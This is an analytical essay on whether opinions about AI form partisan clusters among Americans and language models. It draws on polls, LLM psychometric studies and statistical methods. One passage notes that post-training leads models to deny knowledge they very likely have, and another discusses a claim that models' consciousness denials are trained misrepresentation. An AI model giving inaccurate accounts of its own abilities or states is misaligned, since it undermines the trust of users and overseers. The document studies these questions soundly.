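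Liberals and conservatives have only recently diverged in how much they worry that AI will wipe out humanity. Three years ago they were about equally worried, at 42% and 45%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026 the share had risen to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%.

A long-standing liberal principle probably doesn't explain this, because liberals held the same principles in 2023 and were no more worried than conservatives. Political loyalty could explain it. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, citing competition with China, so alarm about AI now fits easily with opposition to him. But AI also became far more capable over those three years, and liberals may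 have followed the news more closely or trusted its sources more. Some people may also have started or stopped calling themselves liberal. Averages from two years can't separate these explanations.

On other questions about risk, the gap between Democrats and Republicans ranges from 9 to 24 points. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). A separate YouGov survey about technology in general found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end the human race. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held that view.

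| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change is happening (for comparison) | 92% | 55% | 37 | AP-NORC |
| Highly concerned about AI's environmental impact | about 67% | about 40% | about 27 | Ramakrishnan and Sanders |
| The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 | YouGov |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 | AP-NORC |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% (liberals) | 44% (conservatives) | 17 | YouGov |
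| Concerned that some technology will end humanity | 46% | 37% | 9 | YouGov |

Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. About eight in ten adults rate human control and worker protection each as extremely or very important. Most people in both parties also support limiting the number of new data centres. The parties disagree more about the other priorities in the poll. Ortutay and Sanders report that Republicans care more about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats more about environmental harm.

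In the September poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would handle it better. This probably limits how much party loyalty can shape people's opinions about AI, at least for now, because many partisans have no leader they trust on the subject.

The people reporters interviewed for these stories fit the stereotypes only loosely. Gedeon Kebede, a Democrat studying computer science, told Ramakrishnan and Sanders that data centres take water from farmers and that many people feel AI is a bubble. This is close to the familiar critical package, but he also wants to keep up with AI so he can compete for jobs. Eriech Tapia, a Republican, believes data centres help keep the country competitive but worries about how much electricity they use.

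There are no known figures by party on whether people think AI is sentient. The questions in the table also don't measure beliefs about what AI can do. Worry is a poor substitute for those beliefs, because someone who fears misuse, or a badly made system in charge of something important, could have a low opinion of AI's abilities. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, compared with 33% who were more concerned about AI agents doing harm on their own.

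### The argument over the left

The table shows that the side of the American public that worries more about the environment also worries more about human extinction. This is surprising given that Bender and Hanna combine alarm about AI's use of energy and water with contempt for the idea that AI might wipe out humanity.

Kagan-Kans, who wrote the Transformer essay about "buttressed beliefs", argues that the left dismisses AI, and cites the magazine *n+1*'s prediction that progress would stall. For liberal voters, this claim looks wrong, or at least badly out of date. Three in five of them now worry that AI will end humanity, and few people would fear that from a technology they expected to stall. The claim may still be true of left-wing writers and academics, since a magazine's contributors are a tiny and unusual part of the left.

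*Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, a reply, is more favorable to the left. Polls offer some support for its claim if winning means moving public opinion towards regulation. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. But many of those people are not on the left, and the left could win the argument about regulation while still underestimating what AI can do.

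The critics' version of the package comes partly from an older split among AI researchers. AI ethics researchers mostly study harms from existing systems, such as discrimination, exploited labour and pollution, while alignment researchers are mostly concerned with future, more capable systems. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, criticised large language models for their energy use, biased training text and lack of understanding. Many readers therefore encountered the environmental complaint and the doubt about understanding together.

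The two camps clashed openly in 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors responded that the letter neglected real, present harms in favour of hypothetical ones. Arguing about priorities is reasonable, because money and political attention spent on one problem are not available for another. But people can easily go from arguing that a claim deserves less attention to arguing that it is false, and limited resources support only the first conclusion. By the time of Field's survey, the online argument had started to turn tribal, with people using labels such as "doomer" and "accelerationist" as insults.

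### From party averages to individual people

Large gaps between parties can coexist with almost no connection between one person's answers. Suppose the country consists of equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Take the AP-NORC figures for concern about AI's environmental impact (67% and 40%) and for the belief that AI is developing too fast (76% and 54%). The first opinion then has a correlation of about 0.27 with party, and the second about 0.23. If party is the only thing that connects the two opinions, their correlation across individuals is the product:

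0.27 × 0.23 ≈ 0.06

With a correlation that low, knowing what someone thinks about AI and the environment would barely help you guess what they think about its speed. Even if 80% of one party and 20% of the other held each opinion, party differences alone would produce a correlation of only 0.36 between the two opinions.

The real correlation could easily be higher than 0.06, because factors other than party, such as distrust of the industry, might also connect the answers. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People in either party who distrust them may believe the worst about water, jobs and extinction alike. The correlation could also be lower, or even negative, if enough people see talk of extinction as a distraction from environmental harm, as Bender and Hanna do.

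Measuring how people's opinions about AI cluster requires each respondent's answers to several questions. AP-NORC's September poll asked the same 2,140 people about the speed of AI development and about how much priority the government should give to human control and to environmental harm, so a researcher with the data could calculate the correlations between those answers. No known survey would allow this for all four questions.

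On present evidence, opinions on separate AI questions are probably only weakly linked among the American public and considerably more strongly linked among people who argue about AI professionally. The correlation between concern about data centres' water use and concern about extinction also seems to have opposite signs in the two groups. A model that lowered its estimate of extinction risk after a discussion of data centres and water would match the professional critics, while one that raised it would be closer to the average liberal voter.

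## Measuring a package from correlations

We can calculate a correlation between two questions only if the answers to both vary. In a survey, they vary because different people give different answers. Asking one language model the four questions once gives only one answer to each, which isn't enough to calculate a correlation. Researchers can get more answers by asking many models, having one model play many people, or asking one model the same questions repeatedly. The correlation means something different in each case, even though it looks the same.

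### Where the variation comes from

If each model counts as one respondent, the correlations describe how the available models differ. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 psychological questionnaires developed for people. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation in the scores, although the questionnaires covered subjects as different as empathy, mindfulness and the need for certainty. This dimension partly reflected how readily a model endorses statements about inner experience.

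Models can differ in a consistent way across many topics, but this doesn't show that any single model connects those topics. Suppose one developer trains its models to deny being conscious and separately decides to train them to be modest about AI's abilities, while another developer does neither. The two answers will correlate across the developers' models even if neither answer affects the other within any model.

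Having one model play many people produces as much variation as a researcher wants. But the correlations then reflect how the model associates human opinions with one another, which may be nothing like the pattern in the answers it gives without a role. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, argue that a model has no single ideology to measure, only a different pattern of answers for each role and set of instructions. Personas such as an "environmental activist" and a "start-up founder" also build part of the package into the prompts. It is safer to use profiles of real survey respondents and leave out their views on AI.

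Repeating the questions to one model comes closest to testing whether that model's answers depend on one another, but the answers can correlate across repeats only if something they share varies, such as the language, the introduction or the earlier part of the conversation. If each question gets its own conversation and the same wording every time, nothing connects the model's third answer about water with its third answer about sentience, so the two will be uncorrelated however strong the package is.

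In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, for example, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) put the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a popular political quiz, to five models in English, Spanish and French. On scales from −10 to 10, GPT-3.5 scored 4.8 points further right economically and 4.2 points more authoritarian socially in French than in English. Economic and social answers that shift together like this will correlate across languages, but the switch to French caused both shifts, and neither set of answers need have influenced the other.

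### Collecting the answers

A test needs several items for each of the four questions, because the wording of any one item has its quirks. The researcher should also score the questions separately, because a combined total can hide opposing positions. Aldahoul and colleagues compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters, and found that a model could look moderate overall while being more liberal than strong Democrats on one topic and more conservative than strong Republicans on another.

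Half the items should state a claim and half should state its opposite. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, explain why with a simple model of how a respondent answers. Let *θ* be the respondent's view, *m* the midpoint of the scale, and *b* the response bias, a tendency to answer high or low whatever the statement. Leaving out random noise:

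answer to the claim = *θ* + *b*

answer to its opposite = 2*m* − *θ* + *b*

The view is *m* plus half the difference between the answers, and the bias is half their sum minus *m*. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability that at least one AI system has subjective experience and, in another conversation, a 60% probability that none does. Its view is 50 + (70 − 60)/2 = 55%, and its bias is (70 + 60)/2 − 50 = 15 points. The correction works less well near 0% and 100%, where the bias can't move an answer much further.

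Each item should have its own conversation, as in Levy Yeyati and colleagues' study, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a finding that models' answers become more socially desirable, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, as they work through a questionnaire.

Splitting a questionnaire across conversations can change the answers. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had models play Lithuanian employees and presented the questions in several ways. Using twelve separate conversations instead of one shifted the scores of one model, Llama 4 Maverick, by 1.26 standard deviations. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attribute such shifts to the model playing its character less consistently. A model answering without a character doesn't have that problem, so asking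 it the questions both in one conversation and in separate ones would show how much of its package comes from pressure to stay consistent within a conversation.

The test should also allow free-text answers. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) points out that most political questionnaires force a choice on a fixed scale, which leaves no room for a refusal. The paper instead estimates how likely a model is to avoid responding to a statement and, separately, which way it leans when it does respond. This matters for questions about sentience because OpenAI chose to have ChatGPT leave open whether it is conscious, and recording such a reply as 50% would wrongly count it as a moderate opinion.

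Multiple-choice and free-text answers agree only partly. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), scores from the two formats for the same political questions correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the political scale in 70.6% of cases. Free text also needs a judge to score it, usually another language model. If the judge treats the questions as a package, its scores could correlate even when the respondent's views don't. The judge should therefore score each answer without seeing the respondent's other answers.

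Finally, each item needs several runs with the usual randomness on. Levy Yeyati and colleagues note that with the randomness off, a model gives essentially the same response each time, so counting the repeats as independent would exaggerate the amount of data. Some of the runs should use other wordings or languages. In their study, four or five of the ten pairs of models swapped places in the ranking when the language changed from English to Spanish or French.

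A full test of 50 models, with six items per question, two formats and five runs, would take 12,000 short requests. Kauk spent about $35 on 3,330 requests, so cost is not much of an obstacle.

### From six correlations to one number

Suppose the six pairwise correlations among four questions are all 0.5. We first rescale the answers so that each question has a variance of 1, for a total variance of 4. The first factor (strictly, the first principal component) is the weighted sum of the answers that captures as much of this total as possible. When all six correlations equal *r*, and *r* is zero or more, it captures 1 + 3*r*. Here that is 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5%.

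Another summary is the effective number of dimensions, which is roughly how many separate opinions the four answers contain. It equals 16 divided by the sum of the squared entries in the four-by-four grid of correlations, including each answer's correlation of 1 with itself. The grid here has four ones and twelve entries of 0.5, so the squares add up to 4 + 12 × 0.25 = 7. The effective number of dimensions is 16/7, or about 2.3, compared with 4 for independent answers.

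| Correlation between every pair | Variance explained by the first factor | Effective number of dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 4 |
| 0.25 | 43.75% | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 2.3 |
| 0.75 | 81.25% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 |

The first factor's share depends on the number of answers. It can't fall below 25% with four answers, but with 45 it could be as low as about 2%, so 62.5% here doesn't mean a stronger package than Plisiecki and colleagues' 47.1%. Chance also inflates the share in small samples. To estimate by how much, a researcher can repeatedly shuffle each question's answers among the models, which removes any real connection between answers, and recalculate the factor each time. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used a similar check when testing whether models reproduce the structure of a human questionnaire about work engagement. The average match was 0.86, where 1 is perfect, but shuffled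 data scored 0.76, and ten of the 37 models did no better than chance.

Reversing the sign of every correlation that involves environmental harm leaves both summaries unchanged, so neither shows which view of environmental harm goes with which views on the other questions. A group of models that resembles the professional critics would get the same 62.5% as a group that resembles the polls, where alarm about the environment goes with alarm about extinction. The summaries also mix warranted links, such as the one between capability and human survival, with unwarranted ones. The six separate correlations therefore matter more than either summary.

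Michael and colleagues analysed their 2022 survey of language researchers this way. Concern about the carbon footprint of large models correlated at 0.38 with the view that the field focuses too much on scale, and at −0.28 with the view that a model trained on images as well as text could understand language. These correlations match the critics' package, but they are fairly weak. The first factor combined belief in machine understanding with a lack of concern about carbon, and it explained only 11.7% of the variation across 101 opinions and personal characteristics. In the second factor, concern about carbon went with the belief that the field was moving towards AGI, so the same opinion can belong to two different packages even within one profession.

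### Third variables and unreliable answers

Suppose that, across models, the probability that AI can do a day's software work correlates at 0.42 with the estimate of AI's share of the world's electricity. Newer models give higher answers to both, and release date correlates at 0.7 with the first answer and 0.6 with the second. A partial correlation estimates what would remain if all the models had the same release date. For answers *x* and *y* and a third variable *z*, it is

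(*r*<sub>xy</sub> − *r*<sub>xz</sub> × *r*<sub>yz</sub>) / √[(1 − *r*<sub>xz</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>yz</sub>²)]

The numerator is 0.42 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0, so release date explains the whole correlation. If the original correlation had been 0.60, the partial correlation would be 0.18/0.57, or about 0.32, and something other than release date would have to explain the rest.

This works only if we can measure the third variable well. Kauk uses a model's price as a stand-in for its capability and calls it an imperfect proxy. Suppose capability is the third variable in the example, but price captures only half the variation in it. The correlations of 0.7 and 0.6 with capability become 0.49 and 0.42 with price, and controlling for price leaves a partial correlation of 0.27, which looks like a package. We can also control for too much. Adjusting for a model's general enthusiasm about AI would remove the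 package we are looking for.

Unreliable answers have the opposite effect and hide packages. Reliability is the share of the variation in the answers that reflects stable differences between respondents instead of random changes from one run to the next. If the random errors in two answers are independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of *x* × reliability of *y*)

Kauk's question about extinction had a reliability of 0.54 for a single answer and 0.85 for the average of five. If two questions both had a reliability of 0.54, a true correlation of 0.6 between them would appear as about 0.32. If both had a reliability of 0.85, it would appear as 0.51. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities recovers the true correlation, but this would overestimate it if both answers came from the same conversation and shared their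 errors.

Reliability also matters when comparing models with people. Suppose the true correlation is 0.4 in both, but the reliability is 0.6 for people and 0.9 for models. The observed correlations would be 0.24 and 0.36, so the models would seem to exaggerate the human package by half. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found a gap in this direction when they asked the same personas the same questions 20 times. The median reliability across models was 0.87, compared with a published figure of 0.78 for people. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, warn of the opposite error, in which random answering lowers excessive correlations until they look human, so they compare methods at the same level of reliability.

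### False packages and hidden ones

Response bias can probably create the false appearance of a package more easily than anything else can. Meyer and colleagues gave personality and risk questionnaires to 56 models. People who agree with "I worry about things" tend to disagree with "I keep my cool", and scores on the two kinds of item correlated at −0.82 across people but +0.68 across models. Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models on the personality questionnaire, compared with 9–16% for people. On questionnaires with few or no reversed items, the models' answers to different items correlated at 0.61 on average, which looks like a coherent personality, but the average was about zero on balanced questionnaires.

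The bias can also be towards answering "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on English legal texts and found that yes/no wording made them all answer "no" more often. Four did so even when the question began "Do you disagree", where "no" meant agreeing.

If two views are unrelated but the same bias affects both answers, the answers will correlate by

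variance of the bias / (variance of the bias + variance of the views)

A bias that varies as much as the views do would therefore produce a correlation of 0.5 between unrelated views. If every item asserted that AI is sentient, capable, dangerous or harmful to the environment, the bias would raise all six correlations. The result would resemble the pattern in the polls and hide the critics' pattern. The bias may be weaker for factual questions about AI than for questions about personality, but nobody has measured it for the four questions here.

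Counting related models as separate cases can also create a false package. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) explains that societies with a shared history are not independent examples. Biologists face the same problem with related species, and *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (2015) notes that in extreme cases a whole set of species counts as only one observation. Models from the same developer often share training data and policies. If forty models came from two developers, one cautious on every topic and the other bold, their answers on different topics could correlate almost perfectly even though there are really only two cases.

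Kauk's analysis gives each developer its own baseline. *Computational Typology* (2025), which discusses statistical methods for comparing languages, goes further and estimates one correlation between language families and another within them. Using this method on language models would separate differences between developers from differences between one developer's models, but it would need a lot of data. In one of the linguistic examples, the within-family correlation was 0.50, with a plausible range of −0.67 to 0.98.

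The developer's name is only a rough guide to how similar two models are. Plisiecki and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 on their main dimension, while GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, the lowest of all 50 models. Researchers can also infer family trees from models' text using PhyloLM, a method described in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). It compares the first four characters of models' replies much as a geneticist compares variants of a gene.

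Differences in capability can produce a correlation even when no model connects the topics. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that the smallest models it tested score near the political centre because they fail to engage with the statements. Suppose half the models in a sample answer 50% to everything, while the more capable half all give 10% to a claim about AI sentience and 90% to a claim about AI capability. The correlation across the sample is −1, although the answers don't vary within either half. Leaving out models that give the same answer to a claim and its opposite would remove the worst cases. Five of Meyer and colleagues' 56 models gave the same number to every item on the personality questionnaire.

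Old training data can produce correlations that look like the critics' package. A model whose training data ends in 2024 will tend to underestimate what AI systems can do in December 2026. It will also tend to overestimate the energy needed for a chatbot answer, because the energy for a given task has been falling fast. In a sample of older and newer models, low estimates of capability would then go with high estimates of energy per answer only because of the age of the training data. AI's share of the world's electricity has been rising, so older models would tend to underestimate it, and low estimates of capability would go with low estimates of that share. Researchers can compare models with similar cut-off dates or give every model the same recent figures, though the figures might affect the other answers.

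A package is hard to detect from correlations when models give nearly identical answers. The 241 models in Kauk's study varied only a fifth as much as AI researchers in their estimates of extinction risk. If two answers would correlate at 0.5 in a group as varied as the researchers, cutting the spread of one answer to a fifth would reduce the correlation to about 0.11, assuming a linear relationship with even scatter. With 50 models, chance alone often produces correlations up to about 0.28 in either direction, so a correlation of 0.11 could not be distinguished from chance.

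If every model had learned the same package equally well, they would all give the same low probability of sentience and the same high estimate of water use. The answers wouldn't vary between models, so there would be no correlation to calculate. Detecting a package that all models share requires an experiment that changes one of a model's answers and measures whether the model's other answers change too.

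## What models say about AI when asked directly

Before testing whether one answer affects another, researchers need to know what models answer when nobody is trying to influence them. The best data are about human survival. In November 2026, Kauk asked models from 33 developers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Kauk took the models from OpenRouter, a platform that sells access to many companies' models, and left out those built for narrower jobs, such as coding or generating images. Each model gave a probability, a range meant to have a 90% chance of containing the right figure, the most likely main cause and a short explanation.

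The comparison group is 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question in a 2023 survey.

| Stated probability | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The typical model gives a higher risk than the typical researcher, but the researchers' mean is higher because some of them gave very high figures. More strikingly, the models' figures vary much less than the researchers'. Part of this difference comes from the method, since each model's figure is an average of five answers and each researcher answered once. Given the reliabilities of 0.54 for one answer and 0.85 for the average of five, single answers from the models would have a standard deviation of roughly 5.8 points, still only a quarter of the researchers'. Single answers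 are noisy enough that a user who gets 8% from one chatbot and 12% from another has learned very little about how the two differ.

Newer models agree more closely. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among those released since, although newer models did not give higher or lower estimates on average. More expensive models gave higher estimates. For an otherwise typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% at $16. Since expensive models tend to be more capable, they may understand the danger better, or they may just remember more of what people have written about it. This result links a model's price to its answer about survival, but it doesn't show whether models that think AI is more capable also think it is more dangerous, because Kauk didn't ask them how capable AI is.

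Longer reasoning barely changed the models' estimates, but the top of their 90% range was 2.7 percentage points higher at maximum reasoning than at medium. The models named loss of control over AI as the cause in 88% of answers and almost never chose malicious use. Americans in the Quinnipiac poll worried more about misuse, though that poll asked about harm in general.

Kauk doubts that the estimates are independent judgements. In 18% of the explanations, the model referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters, and the survey question and its published results may have been in the training data. All the answers came from one English prompt on one platform, so we don't know how much the 10% figure would change with different wording or in another language. Kauk suggests testing whether the figure persists in models trained without the published estimates.

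### Do models say they are conscious?

Most models deny being conscious, but how often they do depends heavily on the question. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) asked models from the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families roughly 50 general questions about sentience. They asked each question about the model itself, about language models in general and about humans, and also asked a negated form of each version. The models consistently said that humans are conscious and that they themselves are not. Qwen3-32b also said that language models in general are not conscious.

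In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt asked seven commercial models what direct subjective experience, if any, was present in the conversation. Without an earlier prompt, six of the models reported none in any of their 50 attempts, while the seventh, Claude 4 Opus, reported some every time. When Claude 4 Opus first wrote about consciousness as a concept, it reported experience only 22% of the time. Berg and colleagues think the word "consciousness" probably triggers a disclaimer that the model learned in post-training.

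A gentler approach produces far fewer denials. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) analysed 4,595 conversations with 115 models. Each model chose a creative writing prompt "purely for your own enjoyment", responded to it, and then described what its thinking had been like. Only 11.4% of the first answers denied having preferences, and 18.0% of the final ones denied experience. The instructions for the last step cited recent research on introspection, which may have encouraged models to go along with the request.

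Denial rates varied widely between developers. Models in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family gave denials 82–95% of the time at both steps. GPT-5.1 gave them 5% of the time at the first step and 85% at the last. Meta's Llama models almost never gave them, even though the Llama models that Kaiser and Enderby tested denied being sentient when asked outright. A researcher could therefore classify the same model family as deniers or non-deniers, depending on the test.

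DeTure infers from the differences between developers that denial is company policy, and calls it trained misrepresentation. The inference is plausible, but calling the denials misrepresentation requires evidence that they are false, and a model's ability to choose a writing prompt doesn't show that it experiences anything. Kaiser and Enderby looked for such evidence by training classifiers on models' internal activity to detect whether a model treats the true answer to a question as yes or no. They found no clear sign that the denials were untruthful. But if post-training changed the model's internal representation of the answer as well as its words, a classifier couldn't distinguish a learned policy from a conclusion based on evidence.

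### When the developer has chosen the answer

Some developers publish what they want their models to say about consciousness. *James Diacoumis's Shortform* describes a change to OpenAI's Model Spec that replaced categorical denial with an expression of uncertainty. But The Decoder reports that the company's models often just reply "no" when asked whether they are conscious.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude also allows that the model might have some kind of consciousness or moral status, according to *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026). ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* quotes the company as wanting neither to overstate the likelihood that Claude deserves moral consideration nor to "dismiss it out of hand".

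These documents describe intended behaviour, and models don't always comply. In OpenAI's own tests across the whole Model Spec, compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. The documents also change, so two models from the same company may have learned different rules. For example, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values in October 2026, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

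A scripted answer can't show whether a model treats separate questions about AI as one package. Suppose a model has learned from human writing that people who complain about AI's water use also dismiss machine consciousness. Without a script, its stated probability of AI sentience might fall from 15% to 5% after a conversation about water. If its developer has trained it to reply that nobody knows, it will say so both before and after the conversation, and researchers will wrongly conclude that it keeps the two questions separate. The association could still affect answers that the script doesn't cover, such as whether a company should spend money on AI welfare.

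Models may still give scripted answers when asked about AI in general, as in the scoreable claim about sentience. Qwen3-32b denied that it or language models in general are sentient. Questions about systems that no policy is likely to mention, such as a detailed simulation of a mouse's brain, might work better.

### Capability and the environment

None of these studies asked models how much AI systems can do. The nearest evidence is a set of findings, cited by Kauk, that models can to some degree predict which questions they will answer correctly, and can predict their own behaviour in simple tasks better than other models can. If these predictions improve as models become more capable, models' estimates of extinction risk may come to depend partly on what they can actually do. The closer agreement among newer models would fit that explanation, but newer models may also agree because they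 share more training data.

Developers' safety rules can distort what a model says about its own abilities. To train their classifiers, Kaiser and Enderby needed questions that models tend to answer falsely, so they asked whether the models knew how to assemble firearms or synthesise illegal drugs. Post-training encourages models to deny such knowledge even when they very likely have it. To find out how capable a model thinks AI is, researchers should therefore ask about harmless tasks, such as a day of ordinary software work.

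No known study has measured what models say about AI's use of energy and water. On the environment in general, *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) gave 31 models 17 questions from a survey of 2,552 German adults, seven on emotional concern and ten on how people think about environmental problems. Nineteen models scored above the German average on both sets, and only four scored below it on both. Most differences were modest, with 22 models within one standard deviation of the German results.

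The models' green attitudes didn't lead to high estimates of environmental damage. When Kunkel and colleagues asked what a tonne of carbon dioxide costs society and what emitting it should cost, most models answered between 50 and 200 euros, while Germany's environment agency puts the damage at 300. A model could likewise express great concern about AI's footprint but give a low figure for a chatbot's energy use, so a general environmental survey is a poor substitute for asking about AI directly.

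The survey also shows how a rule about one topic could affect the score on another. Three Claude models and GPT-4.1 scored particularly high on the thinking questions but rather low on the emotional ones, such as whether the respondent feels concerned about the environment we are leaving to future generations. A model trained to be cautious about claiming feelings might score low on these even if it treats pollution as a serious problem. Kunkel and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is right, models that deny being conscious would also tend to score lower on environmental concern, and the correlation would not reflect their views on the environment.

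### One side or several?

Models' answers about party politics offer a rough comparison, because there we can check whether one model takes the same side on many issues. Aldahoul and colleagues gave 41 models 46 policy questions from a large survey of American voters. They scored each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then calculated the variance of each respondent's answers. If a share *p* of the answers fall on one side,

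variance = 4*p*(1 − *p*)

The variance is 0 for someone who always takes the same side and 1 for someone who splits evenly. The median voter had a variance of about 0.79, which corresponds to 73% of answers on one side. Strong partisans averaged 0.61 (81% on one side), and models averaged 0.60 (82%).

The paper's introduction describes most models as about as inconsistent as the median voter, but these figures put them much closer to strong partisans. The prompt told models to pretend to be an American voter, which might have encouraged them to take sides, but dropping that instruction changed the answers only moderately. Agreement with the original answers was about 0.7, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

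Other results are evidence against a single left–right package. Mistral Large was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing, whereas a model that simply took the liberal side should be about equally liberal on every issue. Of the eight models that Aldahoul and colleagues compared issue by issue, Claude was the most conservative on abortion and Gemini was the most conservative on climate. Most models were to the left of strong Democrats on healthcare and welfare, but between the two parties on guns, immigration and taxes.

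Models were also much less consistent when asked to rule on Supreme Court cases. Their median variance was 0.99, so they sided with each party's appointees almost equally often. Aldahoul and colleagues point out that the text of a case rarely makes clear which side is liberal. Models may therefore give consistently partisan answers only when they can recognise the partisan answer from the wording. If so, they might follow an ideological package when asked whether AI threatens workers and communities, but not when asked about watt-hours.

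Much of the consistency seems to come from post-training. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three models before and after post-training. All three were at least as inconsistent as the median voter before it and about as consistent as strong partisans afterwards. The models could have become this consistent without learning to infer one position from another. If the people who rated answers during post-training preferred the liberal answer on both healthcare and climate, a model could learn each preference separately and still appear to have an ideology.

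The lean is harder to see in ordinary use. When Aldahoul and colleagues gave real users' political questions to five newer models, a panel of three other models classified 64–80% of the responses as neutral. The survey questions left little room for neutrality because they only let models support or oppose a policy. They also didn't cover AI, and most were about what the government should do, whereas the four questions about AI are about what is true.

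### What the separate answers leave open

Taken together, the models' default answers don't match the critics' package. Most models deny being conscious and lean pro-environment, which fits the package, but they put the risk of extinction at about 10%, which is too high to count as dismissing it. This evidence is weak because it combines averages from different sets of models and relies on general environmental attitudes.

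Close agreement on one question is even weaker evidence about links between questions. Two models might both put the extinction risk at 10%. After reading that data centres use more water than previously thought, one might repeat its estimate while the other lowers it to 6%. Only the second would be treating the questions as a package, but Kauk's study would record the same 10% for both.

No known study has asked the same models all four questions. Researchers could partly fill this gap by combining Kauk's answers, DeTure's scores and Kunkel and colleagues' results, which are all public. For the models that appear in all three sets, this would give an estimate of extinction risk, a rate of denying experience and a measure of environmental attitudes. It would not cover capability, and the denial rates would mostly reflect the policies of a few developers.

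## How models exaggerate party lines when they play a person

Several research groups have told language models to play survey respondents and measured which political and philosophical opinions the models group together. In the largest comparison with American surveys, the simulated respondents followed their party's line far more closely than real people do.

### From bundled text to bundled answers

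A model in training predicts the next words better if it can infer what kind of person wrote the previous ones. Suppose half the people who write about AI are critics and half are enthusiasts. Among the critics, 80% complain about water use and 80% dismiss machine consciousness. Among the enthusiasts, both figures are 20%. Within each group, the two opinions are unrelated.

A passage now opens with a complaint about water. Since 80% of such complaints come from critics, the probability that the writer is a critic rises from 50% to 80%. The probability that the same writer will go on to dismiss machine consciousness becomes

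0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The probability was 0.5 before the complaint, and the passage has not mentioned consciousness. A model that makes this inference predicts the text better than one that stays at 0.5, so training favours the inference.

The inference is sound when it is about writers, but it is a mistake when the model applies it to a question about the world. If a user complains about AI's water use and then asks whether AI is conscious, the complaint is evidence of the user's views, not of whether AI is conscious.

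This process alone would only copy the human pattern. If the model picked its continuations at random in the right proportions, the two opinions would correlate at 0.36 across many passages, as they do among the writers. But if we tell the model to play a critic or an enthusiast and it always gives the most likely answer, every simulated critic will hold both opinions and every simulated enthusiast will hold neither. The correlation will then be 1, even if the model has learned the 80% figure perfectly.

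The training text may also be a poor sample of the public. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of simulated answers about retirement, points out that models learn from a highly selected group of people who choose to write publicly.

### How well a model predicts one opinion from another

In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell (2025) tested whether a model has learned these associations. They asked 376 American adults how much they agreed with 64 statements on a wide range of topics. Some opinions on separate topics were strongly linked. For example, the view that the government should prioritise climate change correlated at 0.58 with the view that more guns are bad for society.

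They then told GPT-4o how a person had answered one statement and asked it to predict the person's answer to another. They did this for every pair of statements and all five possible answers, which took 20,160 prompts. The correlations implied by GPT-4o's predictions matched the human ones well, at 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match. The match was still 0.72 among pairs of statements that differed in meaning, so GPT-4o had learned more than which statements have similar meanings.

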